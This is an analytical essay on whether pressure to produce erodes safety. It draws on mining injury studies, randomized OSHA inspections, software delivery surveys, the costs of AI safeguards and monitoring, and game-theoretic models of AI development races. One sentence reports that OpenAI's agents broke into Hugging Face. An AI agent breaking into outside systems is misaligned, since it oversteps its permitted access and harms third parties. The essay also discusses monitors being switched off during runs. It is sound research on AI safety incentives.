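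Charles and colleagues addressed several rival explanations. Booms bring in inexperienced workers, but injuries also rose among people who had been at the mine for more than six months. Future prices had no effect on present injuries, which is consistent with prices being the cause. The findings are harder to generalise because high prices also make it worthwhile to mine unstable ground that was previously uneconomic, so some of the additional injuries may come from more dangerous rock rather than less care. The violations count against this being the full explanation. The figure for violations involving high negligence would be better evidence, but the paper gives it as 0.05% in one place and 6% in another.

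Hard times can raise injuries too. In *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health*, McManus and Schaur found that growing imports from China between 1996 and 2007 raised injury rates in competing American industries, particularly at smaller sites. They argue that a firm at risk of closing moves resources from safety to productivity because it may not survive otherwise. Firms can therefore cut back on checking both in a boom, when an extra hour of production is more valuable, and under threat of closure, when it is more urgent.

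### Analysts who watch, and injuries nobody reports

*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found that injury rates were lower at firms with more analysts following them, although Caskey and Ozel's results might suggest the opposite, since analysts' forecasts create the target. The link was stronger at firms with weak internal controls and in industries with few union members, where fewer other people were watching. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts took part.

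The two findings are compatible, because one is about how many analysts follow a firm and the other is about how close the firm comes to their forecast. A firm with twenty analysts may have fewer injuries than one with two, and still have more injuries than usual in a year when it barely meets the forecast. But analysts choose which firms to follow, and they may prefer well-run companies that would have had fewer injuries anyway.

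All of these studies rely on recorded injuries. Suppose a site has 100 injuries in a normal year and records 80 of them. Under pressure it has 110, but supervisors discourage reporting and only 77 (70%) are recorded, so the site's safety appears to have improved. If pressure suppresses reporting like this, the true gap between Caskey and Ozel's two groups is larger than the one they measured.

Reporting bias can also make booms look more dangerous than they are, because workers who fear for their jobs may hide an injury when prices are low and report it when business is good. Charles and colleagues therefore looked separately at traumatic injuries and at injuries that killed someone, disabled them permanently or kept them off work, since these are harder to hide. Both kinds also rose with prices.

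*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reviews research on unreported workplace injuries. Younger workers are less likely to report injuries, small employers are less likely to pass reports on, and minor injuries go unreported most often. OSHA's audits have found little misreporting, but the auditors compare what an employer told OSHA with the employer's own log, so they can't find an injury that a worker never mentioned. There is also indirect evidence that pressure distorts records. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2021 study in which firms that just met their forecasts were nearly 14% more likely to break wage law, including by making staff under-report their hours. The effect of pressure on injury reporting remains largely unmeasured.

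### Do inspections cost firms anything?

Michaels (2025), who ran OSHA from 2009 to early 2017, calls the belief in a trade-off between profit and workplace safety unfounded. He recalls watching the chemical company DuPont cut costs and let its safety programme deteriorate while activist shareholders pressed for higher profits. Managers there evidently expected the cuts to raise profits, at least for a while. To find out whether improving safety reduces output, researchers need something that makes firms safer for reasons unrelated to their performance, and random inspections come close.

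Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 California workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar workplaces they had not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected sites relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 18%, and injury costs fell by 26%. The researchers found no loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness, and inspected firms were no more likely to close.

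California chose firms for inspection at random, but nobody could reconstruct the list from which it had drawn them. The researchers therefore could not select a random comparison group, and instead matched each inspected firm with another in the same industry and region. For that reason, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, rates its causal evidence as moderate. The news site Capital & Main quoted Toffel as saying that inspections "didn't cost firms enough that we could detect it". With 409 pairs of firms, the study could easily have missed a small cost.

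The same three researchers then found a better experiment in federal OSHA inspections between 2001 and 2010. Many OSHA offices had too many dangerous workplaces on their lists to visit them all, so software chose at random which ones to inspect. The researchers' pre-specified analysis covered 13,251 sites. According to Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, sites chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries (those that kept someone off work). The p-value was 0.07, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among sites that inspectors actually visited, the fall was 4%.

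In the published version, Johnson and colleagues report that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Much of the difference from the earlier figure comes from how they treated sites that lost the lottery. By the end of the fourth year after the draw, inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen sites and 28% of the others, so a simple comparison of the two groups understates the effect of an inspection. The adjustment is reasonable, but the 9% is an estimate of the effect of being inspected. The lottery directly tested the effect of being chosen, which was a reduction of about 3.5% in the final sample.

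The later trial found no significant effect, good or bad, on sales, employment or business survival, according to Arnold Ventures. The researchers had also planned to analyse business outcomes in the published paper but left them out. They estimate the full social cost of a serious injury at about $53,500, so 2.4 fewer injuries are worth roughly $128,000, which looks large next to the $3,400 or so that an inspection cost OSHA. Much of that benefit goes to workers and the public, so inspections can be worthwhile even if the employer loses money.

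### Coal mines that lost output

Studies of coal mines measure output more directly, in tons per hour or per miner, and find larger costs. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015) studied the effects of mine deaths and disasters, which lead inspectors to visit more often and make a future accident more expensive for the owner. Just after a disaster, minor accidents at mines elsewhere in the same state fell by 23% and deaths by 68%. The researchers valued this reduction at up to $2 per hour worked, but output fell by up to $14 per hour worked, and mines employed 11% more managers.

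On those figures, mines gave up as much as seven dollars of coal for each dollar of safety. But both figures are upper estimates, and the researchers call the evidence for the lost output limited. Besides changing what an accident costs a company, a nearby disaster may frighten miners into working more slowly, which would cut output without any decision by the company.

In *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity*, Li (2022) studied the MINER Act, a 2006 US law that created penalties of up to $220,000 for "flagrant" violations. After inspectors issued such a penalty, injuries at the mine fell by 20% and productivity by 6%. The lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries.

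Inspectors had just found a serious problem at these mines, so the results may not apply to typical mines. If an unusually bad spell led to the citation, injuries would probably have fallen somewhat without the citation. Part of the earlier productivity may also have come from breaking the rules, in which case the 6% measures what the mine had been gaining from the violations. Li's comparison counts the savings from fewer injuries. If the changes also made a fatal explosion less likely, and that benefit was worth another 30 cents per dollar saved on injuries, society's gains would equal the mine's losses.

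### The Oregon companies that outlived safer ones

For *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (2020), Mark Pagell of University College Dublin and six colleagues followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. They found that organisations with safe workplaces were less likely to survive, though most of the team had expected the opposite. According to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, organisations with injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without.

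The link between higher claims and better survival was strongest among large, older companies. Among companies with more than 100 employees, survival improved as claims rose to about $9 million a quarter, a level hardly any company would reach. Companies with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing. High claims were more likely to harm young or fast-growing companies.

This shows that companies benefit from being dangerous only if injury claims are a fair measure of safety. Pagell and his colleagues counted only disabling claims, in which a worker missed at least three days or might never fully recover. This was sensible because serious injuries are hard to hide. Even with perfect reporting, though, claims are a flawed measure of how carefully a company works. Suppose one worker in 100 has a disabling injury each year. A company of ten people then has a 90% chance of a year without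 a claim, while a company of 500 has less than a 1% chance. The researchers compared organisations of similar size, which removes much of this problem, but a year without a claim at a small firm is still mostly luck.

Demand is a more serious difficulty. In the study by Charles and colleagues, higher metal prices raised injury rates and kept more mines open. If strong demand had the same effects in Oregon, busy companies would have had more claims and survived longer for reasons unrelated to any savings on safety. Pagell and colleagues controlled for growth and output per worker, but sometimes only through proxies, so some of the effect of demand may remain.

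The study is good evidence that the market does not reliably drive out employers who injure people. It is weaker evidence that an employer could stay in business longer by becoming more dangerous, because the data could not show why claims and survival were associated.

### Why the answers differ

The studies of cost asked about different changes and measured different things.

| Study | What differed between workplaces | Measure of cost | Result |
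|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | A random inspection | Sales, jobs, credit, survival | No detectable loss |
| Federal trial, as summarised by Arnold Ventures | Selection for an inspection | Sales, jobs, survival | No significant effect |
| Gowrisankaran and colleagues | A mining disaster in the same state | Value of output per hour | Loss of up to $14, on limited evidence |
| Li | A citation for a flagrant violation | Output per miner | 6% lower |
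| Pagell and colleagues | Injury claims | Survival | Up to 56% longer with claims |

The cost of improving safety depends mostly on how much a workplace has to change. An ordinary inspection may lead a factory to fit a guard or repair a ladder, which takes an afternoon. A mine that has to change how it supports its roof everywhere may lose some output on every shift. The first improvements are usually cheap and each further one tends to cost more, so researchers who study small changes at badly run sites tend to find that safety is nearly free.

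The measures also differ in how easily they can be used to detect a loss. A 6% fall in output per miner is easy to find in a mine's production records, but it might not show up as a fall in sales or employment, because the company could hire more people to make up the lost output. Annual sales also vary for many reasons unrelated to inspections. The California and federal studies therefore can't rule out a productivity loss of the size that Li found.

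The studies also differ in the time they cover. Charles and colleagues measured the effect of prices one quarter later, the federal trial followed sites for several years, and Pagell and colleagues covered 25 years. An hour of training reduces output that day, while the injuries it prevents would have happened over the following years. A short study will therefore capture more of the lost output than of the prevented injuries.

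Comparing one company with another can also give a different answer from following one company over time. Grayson (2000), in *Safety Vs. Productivity And Other Factors In U.S. Underground Coal Mines*, found that larger mines were more productive and had more severe injuries, with a correlation of 0.65. Among mines of similar size, the more productive ones had less severe injuries, with correlations between −0.26 and −0.43. A good manager may run a mine that is safer and more productive than its neighbour, yet still cut training when prices rise. So the claim that safe companies do better, a common version of the no trade-off claim, can be true of a whole industry and still give little guidance to a manager who is a week behind schedule.

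### Low injury rates and major accidents

Most workplace injuries are strains, falls and blows from moving objects. Major accidents, such as refinery explosions, happen when people lose control of a dangerous process. Engineers call the prevention of these accidents "process safety", and it requires different equipment and work from preventing common injuries. For example, handrails and gloves reduce injuries but do not fix a faulty pressure valve.

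A company can have few injuries and still be close to a disaster. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board found that a low rate of personal injuries had given managers a misleading picture of process safety. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded five years later, killing 11 people, company officials were visiting that day, partly to praise the crew for seven years without a serious injury. Two cases can't show how often a major hazard exists despite good injury figures.

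The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that when OSHA chooses which firms to inspect by injury rate alone, it visits many that are fully compliant. It also misses firms whose rates are low because they underreport injuries or because their hazards have not yet seriously hurt anyone.

Some evidence suggests that pressure affects rare risks more than common ones. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, followed 4,257 American coal mines, some of which passed between private owners and publicly traded companies. After a publicly traded company took over a mine, the mine produced 13.2% more coal per hour, and deaths rose fourfold relative to the sample average. Violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, mainly at the mines whose productivity had risen most. Gilje and Wittry found no increase in the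 violations most likely to hurt someone.

Those managers seem to have cut back where they least expected to be caught out. That is a sensible way to save money if each risk is small, but something will eventually go wrong at a mine that takes many small risks. The effects appeared only in years when coal prices were falling, which at first seems to reverse the pattern in metal mines. Gilje and Wittry's explanation is that shareholders can't easily tell bad luck with prices from bad management, so managers of listed companies are under most pressure to show results when prices fall.

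Public listing was not random, and buyers may have chosen mines where they saw room to raise output. Only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever public. Deaths are also so rare that chance can heavily affect the figures. The violation count is more reliable, and inspectors can record a violation before anyone is hurt.

### How much carries over to AI

Some failures of AI systems resemble workplace injuries in that they happen repeatedly and the company bears part of the cost. An insurer that sends out letters drafted by a model will get some wrong every week, customers will complain, and the company will pay for corrections. A developer's service goes down several times a year and loses it money each time. A company can count such failures at different speeds of work and compare their cost with the output, as researchers did with injuries, and it has a financial reason to care about the result.

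The failures that worry people most about frontier models are more like explosions. They are rare or have never happened, and most of the harm would fall on outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Suppose a cut in testing raises the risk of both minor failures and catastrophes by half. A company that had 20 minor failures a month would have 30 and would soon notice. If its yearly risk of a catastrophe rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 667, it would almost certainly see no difference. A study showing that safety paid for itself by preventing minor failures would therefore be weak evidence that a developer profits from preventing a catastrophe.

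The two mechanisms in the mining study apply to AI developers better than its numbers do. A frontier developer in a booming market is like a mine whose metal has just risen in price. Investors' money gives it more to spend on monitoring software and testers. But the boom also makes every hour that engineers and computers spend on the next model more valuable, which raises the opportunity cost of testing the present one. The second effect was larger in the metal mines. Whether it is larger at AI developers is unknown, but their wealth alone is no reason to expect wide safety margins.

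Money helps safety most when a company can use it to buy what it needs without slowing production. In the mines this was equipment, and in AI it may be outside testers, as long as they have enough time. Money helps less when safety work and production need the same scarce input. The computing power that OpenAI uses for monitoring is unavailable for other work, and cash doesn't change that unless the company can quickly get more computing power.

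Caskey and Ozel also found that the gap in injuries was smaller where employers paid more for each injury, where unions were strong, and where a large customer checked safety records. This suggests that pressure would do the most damage where these conditions are absent. AI developers generally lack an equivalent of injury insurance priced on past claims, and nobody could price catastrophes that way because there are no past ones to use. Staff who can safely object and customers who ask about testing are closer to the unions and customer checks in the study. None of the studies tested these conditions at a technology company, and the differences of 5% or 6% among pressured firms were modest even for injuries.

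Counting violations, as Gilje and Wittry did, is a practical way to measure safety erosion that can't be measured from accidents. An AI developer could count the times a test environment turned out to have internet access, someone switched off a monitor during a run, or a model was released before its tests were complete. It should count breaches that seemed unlikely to matter separately, because those were the violations that rose in the coal mines.

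## When safety and speed do not conflict

Random inspections made California workplaces safer at no detectable cost, while coal mines lost output as they became safer. The no trade-off claim, that greater safety does not reduce output, speed or profit, therefore seems to hold for the California workplaces but not for the mines. The claim is hard to assess partly because people use it to mean at least five things, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

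### Five meanings of "no trade-off"

People who say that safety and speed do not conflict sometimes mean that a particular measure improves both. A software company might replace a day of manual checks with automated tests that take ten minutes and catch more faults. To show that this works, it could give the tests to randomly chosen teams and compare their speed and failures with those of the other teams. A good result would justify using those tests, but not other measures.

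A broader claim is that an organisation wastes so much effort that it could improve both safety and speed by cutting the waste. In terms of Hollnagel's trade-off, some of its hours serve neither goal, such as those spent waiting for a signature from someone who doesn't read the document. Records of waiting and rework would be evidence of this. If waste is the explanation, the gains should also shrink as the organisation approaches the best in its industry, and eventually more checking should slow production again.

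The claim that safety pays in the long run allows for a cost now. To test it, researchers have to follow similar firms for years, include the ones that closed, and estimate losses that never happened. Even a guaranteed saving may come too late to interest a company. If $1 million of testing today prevents a loss of $1.5 million in ten years, the return is about 4% a year, and a company that expects 10% from its other projects will spend the money on those.

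Safety can also be a net benefit to society while losing the firm money. Showing this requires an estimate of the total harm and of who would bear it. The firm's accounts aren't enough, because they leave out harm to other people.

Safety work may be cheap on average even when the next improvement is expensive. Suppose a firm tests for 20 days at $50,000 a day and finds 20 serious faults, each of which would have cost $200,000 to repair after release. On average, finding a fault costs $50,000, a quarter of the cost of repairing it later. But if testing in the last five days finds only one of the 20, that fault costs $250,000 to find, and a firm concerned only with repair bills would save money by stopping after 15 days. To see this, the firm would need to count the faults found each day, because an average over the whole period hides the difference.

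Just before a launch, the question that matters is usually how much more testing would cost. A manager who has saved money with an automated test may conclude that another month of testing would pay for itself too, but her evidence is only about the automated test.

### A delay that pays for society and not for the firm

Suppose a firm can delay a release for more testing. The delay costs it $200 million in lost sales and lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident from 5% to 1%. The expected saving is 4% of $10 billion, or $400 million, so waiting leaves society $200 million better off on average.

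The firm would bear only 30% of the loss, through compensation, repairs and customers who leave. Its own expected saving is therefore $120 million. By waiting it would spend $200 million to save $120 million, so it ships. Nobody at the firm has to be careless or to misjudge the risk for this to happen. A firm that cares only about its own money waits when

share of the loss it bears × fall in probability × size of the loss > cost of the delay

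With these figures, the firm would wait only if it bore more than half of the loss. If its share stayed at 30%, the delay would have to cut the risk by more than 6.7 percentage points instead of four. Bankruptcy can lower the share further, because a firm worth $2 billion can't lose more than that. A four-point cut in risk would then save it at most $80 million in expectation.

The example assumes the firm's managers know that the delay cuts the risk by four points. In practice, perhaps nobody knows that figure to within a factor of two. If the delay cuts the risk by only two points, society breaks even, and people who value safety equally could disagree about whether to wait. The finance department can document most of the $200 million, and having firmer evidence for that figure than for the reduction in risk favours shipping before anyone has discussed who bears the loss.

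### Fast and stable software teams

The claim that there is no trade-off has the most support in the software industry. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) calls the trade-off between speed and stability "a myth". DORA is a research group that grew out of a 2013 survey of software teams and has been part of Google Cloud since 2018.

Gene Kim, who worked on that first survey, recalls in the foreword that releasing software used to be so dangerous that many companies did it once a year. The survey suggested that releasing several times a day was reasonable, and that reliability seemed to require smaller releases made far more often. When a release fails, engineers can find the cause more easily among five changes than among 500, and they can undo all five. But Kim adds that teams needed practices that made releases both faster and safer: automated building and testing,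 live monitoring, and software divided into parts that each team could change without waiting for the others.

DORA's 2025 survey had nearly 5,000 respondents. It measured speed by how long a change takes to reach users, how often a team releases, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. It measured instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned fixes. Respondents fell into seven groups. Two of these groups, together nearly 40% of the sample, did well on both speed and stability. Another 10% did badly on both.

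So speed and stability are compatible, but this doesn't show that there is no trade-off between them. A further 15% of respondents worked on stable software that they released slowly, and they reported good products and little burnout. They may release slowly because mistakes in their systems have serious consequences, in which case releasing faster could make those systems less stable. Comparing teams can't show whether it would, just as comparing coal mines of similar size could not show what would happen when a particular mine sped up.

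DORA cites one group, 7% of respondents, as proof that speed without stability is dangerous, but this example also fails, since DORA elsewhere describes the same group as having low throughput. Because recovery time counts toward a team's speed, teams that handle failures well get a better speed score, which would make speed and resilience look somewhat more closely connected than they are.

### Less stable delivery with AI

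Research on AI coding tools casts further doubt on the claim that safety and speed do not conflict. In its 2024 research, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. In the 2025 survey, greater AI use was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability.

Higher volume adds to the problem, as it did for the ten code reviewers. If a team's failure rate rises by 7.2%, from 10% to 10.7%, and its releases increase from 100 to 120 a month, it has almost 13 failures a month instead of 10.

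Google Cloud attributes the result to weak controls, saying that more changes mean more instability without strong automated tests and fast feedback. In the foreword to the 2025 report, Kim describes a trial at Adidas that fits this explanation. Teams with fast feedback, working on loosely connected software, became 20% to 30% more productive, while teams tied to the company's central business systems gained little or nothing. Nathen Harvey, who heads DORA, gave TechTarget an explanation closer to production pressure. He said there is always pressure to move faster, "and then stability kind of comes second".

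All of these DORA findings come from surveys. DORA compared otherwise similar people who used AI to different degrees at one point in time, and did not track teams before and after they adopted it. Teams with unstable software might also turn to AI to help with their backlog. The 2025 measure of adoption combined how much people relied on AI, how often they used it, and how much they trusted its output. Someone who trusts the output may check it less, so the survey can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of trusting it. DORA also cites a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19%, although they believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient.

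DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to building a business case for AI tools. It draws on the 2025 research and adds no new survey. According to InfoQ (2026), the guide tells readers to treat its calculations as "a high-uncertainty estimate". It does contain a version of the claim that safety is beneficial in the long run. DORA expects most organisations to become less productive and less stable at first and to gain later, along a J-shaped curve. Part of the early loss is what DORA calls the verification tax, the time developers spend reviewing generated code that they don't trust.

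DORA calls the depth and duration of the dip in the J-curve unpredictable, so a manager whose releases keep failing can always say that she is still in it. To make the forecast of improvement testable, she would have to write down beforehand how many failures she expects and when they should start to fall.

Machine records offer a check on the surveys. CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically builds and tests code, reports a sharp rise in activity across more than 28 million automated runs in *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026). *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, from the company's newsletter, Confident Commit (2026), covers 22 million runs from August 2026. At the start of the year, teams had struggled with oversized changes and broken builds, and the success rate on the main copy of the code had reached a five-year low. By August that rate had recovered,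 and teams were fixing failures sooner and running more checks in each run. Most were still not delivering software any faster. Work in progress had grown instead, with 40% more activity on unfinished branches on a typical day than in the first quarter.

The figures suggest that the trade-off between speed and stability moved to a later stage of the work. Teams regained stability, but reviewing and combining the code took up much of the time that AI had saved in writing it. CircleCI sells testing, so it has a reason to find that teams need more of it, but its figures come from logs, not people's memories.

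InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify reviewed its controls after the number of code changes it accepted each month more than doubled. It altered its testing, monitoring and ability to undo changes. Speed and stability may well rise together at Spotify, but only because the company spent engineers' time on the controls.

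### The commercial case for safer models

AI developers can reasonably argue that some safety work improves the product. In 2022 OpenAI used human ratings to train its GPT-3 model to follow instructions. Raters preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to those of the original with 175 billion. For the largest version, the additional training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train the original. Anthropic's researchers reported in the same year that, for their larger models, training to be helpful and harmless "improves performance on almost all NLP evaluations", which are tests of language skills. Smaller models lost ability, an effect researchers call an alignment tax.

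Developers also say that safety helps them sell their products. In a December 2025 WIRED interview, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, argued that the market will reward safe AI because companies that rely on a model want one that invents fewer facts and produces less harmful content. Her argument is plausible for failures that the customer notices and pays to correct, such as an insurer's badly drafted letters.

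But the insurer gains nothing if the model also refuses to help a stranger attack a power station, and it can't easily find out whether the model would refuse. A test for such dangers may take weeks and not change the product. The 2022 results are evidence that one kind of training made models both better behaved and more useful, but they don't show how much a developer would lose by delaying a launch to look for rare dangers.

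Sales are also hard to interpret, because a developer known for safety may win customers for another reason, such as a model that writes better code. To isolate the effect of safety, researchers would need to offer buyers models of equal ability and price with different safety records, or track what buyers do after a developer's safety record changes.

### What safeguards cost

Some effects of safety measures on a model's capabilities have been easy for developers to measure. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

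The share of the test that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, so in one way the loss is larger than it looks. Part of the loss was intended, since Moonshot wanted a model that was worse at attacking. But the model also became less useful to people who use the same skills for defence, such as a company looking for holes in its own software. The safeguard undid little of the increase in danger. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking than Moonshot's customers were used to. The test covers only hacking, so it doesn't measure whether the model lost other abilities.

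Filters that block dangerous requests have different drawbacks, since they also refuse some ordinary requests and use extra computing power. Early in 2025 Anthropic published tests of classifiers, smaller models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 a day for a service with a million daily requests, and each answer needed 23.7% more computing power. A year of research made this trade-off much smaller but did not remove it. By January 2026, Anthropic had a version that refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and added roughly 1% to computing costs.

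Monitoring still takes more computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing a task needs, so a company with a fixed supply of chips can run about 17% less work with monitoring than without it.

These figures measure different things and shouldn't be added together. They show that several safeguards developers use have drawbacks, though these can be small. They leave out delay, which is the main drawback when a developer holds a model back.

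### What models of AI races assume

Whether a developer can take that time depends on its competitors, and economists and game theorists have built mathematical models of the problem. Most of these models assume that safety and speed conflict, so they can't be evidence that the conflict exists. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), for example, defines the safe choice as both more expensive and slower. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) assumes only that money spent on responsible development adds less to speed than the same money spent elsewhere. Safety work could still speed up development without being the best use of the next dollar, so the model can hold even if there are many examples of safety work that does.

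*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of an AI race. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

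Suppose n teams choose their safety levels without knowing anyone's ability, including their own. A team that gives up a little safety becomes more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. At the point where these effects balance,

s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

In this model, μ is how much ability matters to the result, and e is how much a team minds losing. When both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they choose full safety and the chance falls to zero. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because a team gains less by cutting safety when ability matters more.

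Even in this model, more competition can make the race safer. When each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams take risks. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Information can also increase the danger. With two teams and μ = e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams learn how able they are.

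Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an industry closer to today's, in which three companies each choose how much computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the value of all three. When a company speeds up, it counts the danger to its own value but ignores the danger to its rivals, much as the firm with 30% of the loss ignored the other 70%. Speeding up also improves its chance of winning the prize for leading the market.

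Gan asks how much one more month must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. For companies that race, the answer is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they prefer money now to money later. κ is how much each month's lead improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the result is about 8.3%. If one rule set the pace for all three companies, none could gain a lead, and they would accept a month's delay in return for a reduction of only 0.25%. Racing companies therefore turn down many delays that would make them better off as a group.

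In this model, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates much of AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule holds them all to the common pace that is best for them, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance is 6%. If the rule could add at most 12 months, the chance would be 47%.

The percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The model leaves out revenue from customers during the race, so it excludes the commercial case for safety.

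One of Gan's results suggests that safety budgets alone may not be enough. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every company must devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the racing companies increase the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. Rasmussen cited traffic studies in which drivers with better brakes behaved similarly.

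### When companies slow down by themselves

Competing companies can still show restraint if they themselves stand to lose enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge improves steadily. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

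When racing carries a low risk of disaster, two competing firms will both race. When the risk is high, both go only as fast as safety knowledge allows, even without a law or contract. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose profits grow by 4% a year when both firms race and by 2% when both keep to the safe pace. Together, the firms do better at the safe pace if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 2% a year. They may still race, because a firm that expects its rival to race can lose by slowing down alone.

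In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster and when firms are patient. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm can build a longer lead before its rival notices. Information is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up, but only if they can see what it is doing.

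Customers could also discourage companies from cutting corners, if they found out which ones had done so. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes a chance that an unsafe company is found out and then sells nothing. Suppose two companies share a market worth $10 million in each round in proportion to their speed. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, and safety costs $1 million. Against a safe rival, an unsafe company earns $6 million if nobody finds out and nothing if somebody does, while a safe company earns $4 million after paying for safety. Safety is therefore the better choice in that round if the chance of discovery is above one in three. This leaves out any prize for finishing first, which would raise the required chance.

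Experiments with people suggest that position in the race also matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind, designed by Domingos and Han, in which a safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. After nine rounds, the average length of a game, a company that always played safe would be 4.5 steps behind one that never did. Players in a laboratory have little at stake compared with a company's directors, and the rules give them no way to be both safe and fast. Still, the result suggests that developers who are behind may be the most tempted to cut testing, a danger that an industry average would hide.

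### What would make the firm wait

The firm with the $200 million delay would decide differently if certain features of its situation changed. Each row below changes one feature and keeps the rest the same.

| Change | Cost of waiting | Firm's expected saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $120 million | Ship |
| Tests give the same answer in half the time | $100 million | $120 million | Wait |
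| The firm bears 60% of the loss | $200 million | $240 million | Wait |
| Half of the delay was time in a queue, which the firm removes | $100 million | $120 million | Wait |
| A test identifies the one release in ten that is dangerous | $200 million | $1.2 billion for that release | Wait for that release |
| Rivals must wait too, and $150 million of the lost sales had gone to them | $50 million | $120 million | Wait |

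Software teams get fast feedback when an automated test fails within minutes. AI developers have it for ordinary faults, such as a model that can't finish a coding task, but they have to build it for rare dangers. Feedback on those dangers can be slow, as when OpenAI needed 25 days to settle whether Astra had reached its Critical level.

Making firms bear more of the loss from an accident works only up to the amount they can pay. Regulators and customers can ask for insurance or evidence of testing before release, which costs firms money whether or not an accident follows.

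Waste is the condition a company can most easily change by itself, but there is only so much of it to remove. Once an organisation has removed its queues, it can't save more time there to offset the time the next safeguard takes.

A firm that can tell which releases are dangerous can delay only those. In the table, one release in ten carries an avoidable 40% risk of the accident and the other nine carry none, for an average of four percentage points. A firm that can't tell them apart will ship all ten, while a firm that can will delay one, which costs $200 million and lowers its own expected losses by $1.2 billion. Developers can seldom identify the dangerous releases this clearly, and a test that wrongly cleared one would be worse than no test if managers trusted it.

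A rule that binds rivals works even if the firm's share of the loss stays at 30%. Most of the $200 million was sales that competitors would have taken, and they can't take those sales if they must wait too. The delay also cost society less than it seemed to, because sales that move from one company to another are not lost to everyone. Gan finds that one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, since its rivals slow down only partly.

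The industry's agreements don't yet have this effect. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company gains as much as before by getting ahead. The audits could still reduce the danger by improving safety work. To change a company's incentives, they would have to be able to delay its releases and those of its competitors on the same terms.

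## Whether frontier AI developers have drifted

Competition gives AI developers a reason to take less care, but theoretical models of AI races can't show that any company has done so. That requires comparing a company's practices at two dates and finding the reasons for any changes. The public record allows a rough comparison of testing times, written safety rules, safeguards on models used internally, and decisions to release models with known faults.

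A developer has drifted if it moved away from its original safety standard in small steps that nobody checked against that standard. A change that the company announced and explained is an open policy change, and it may reflect learning if it followed a finding about the hazard.

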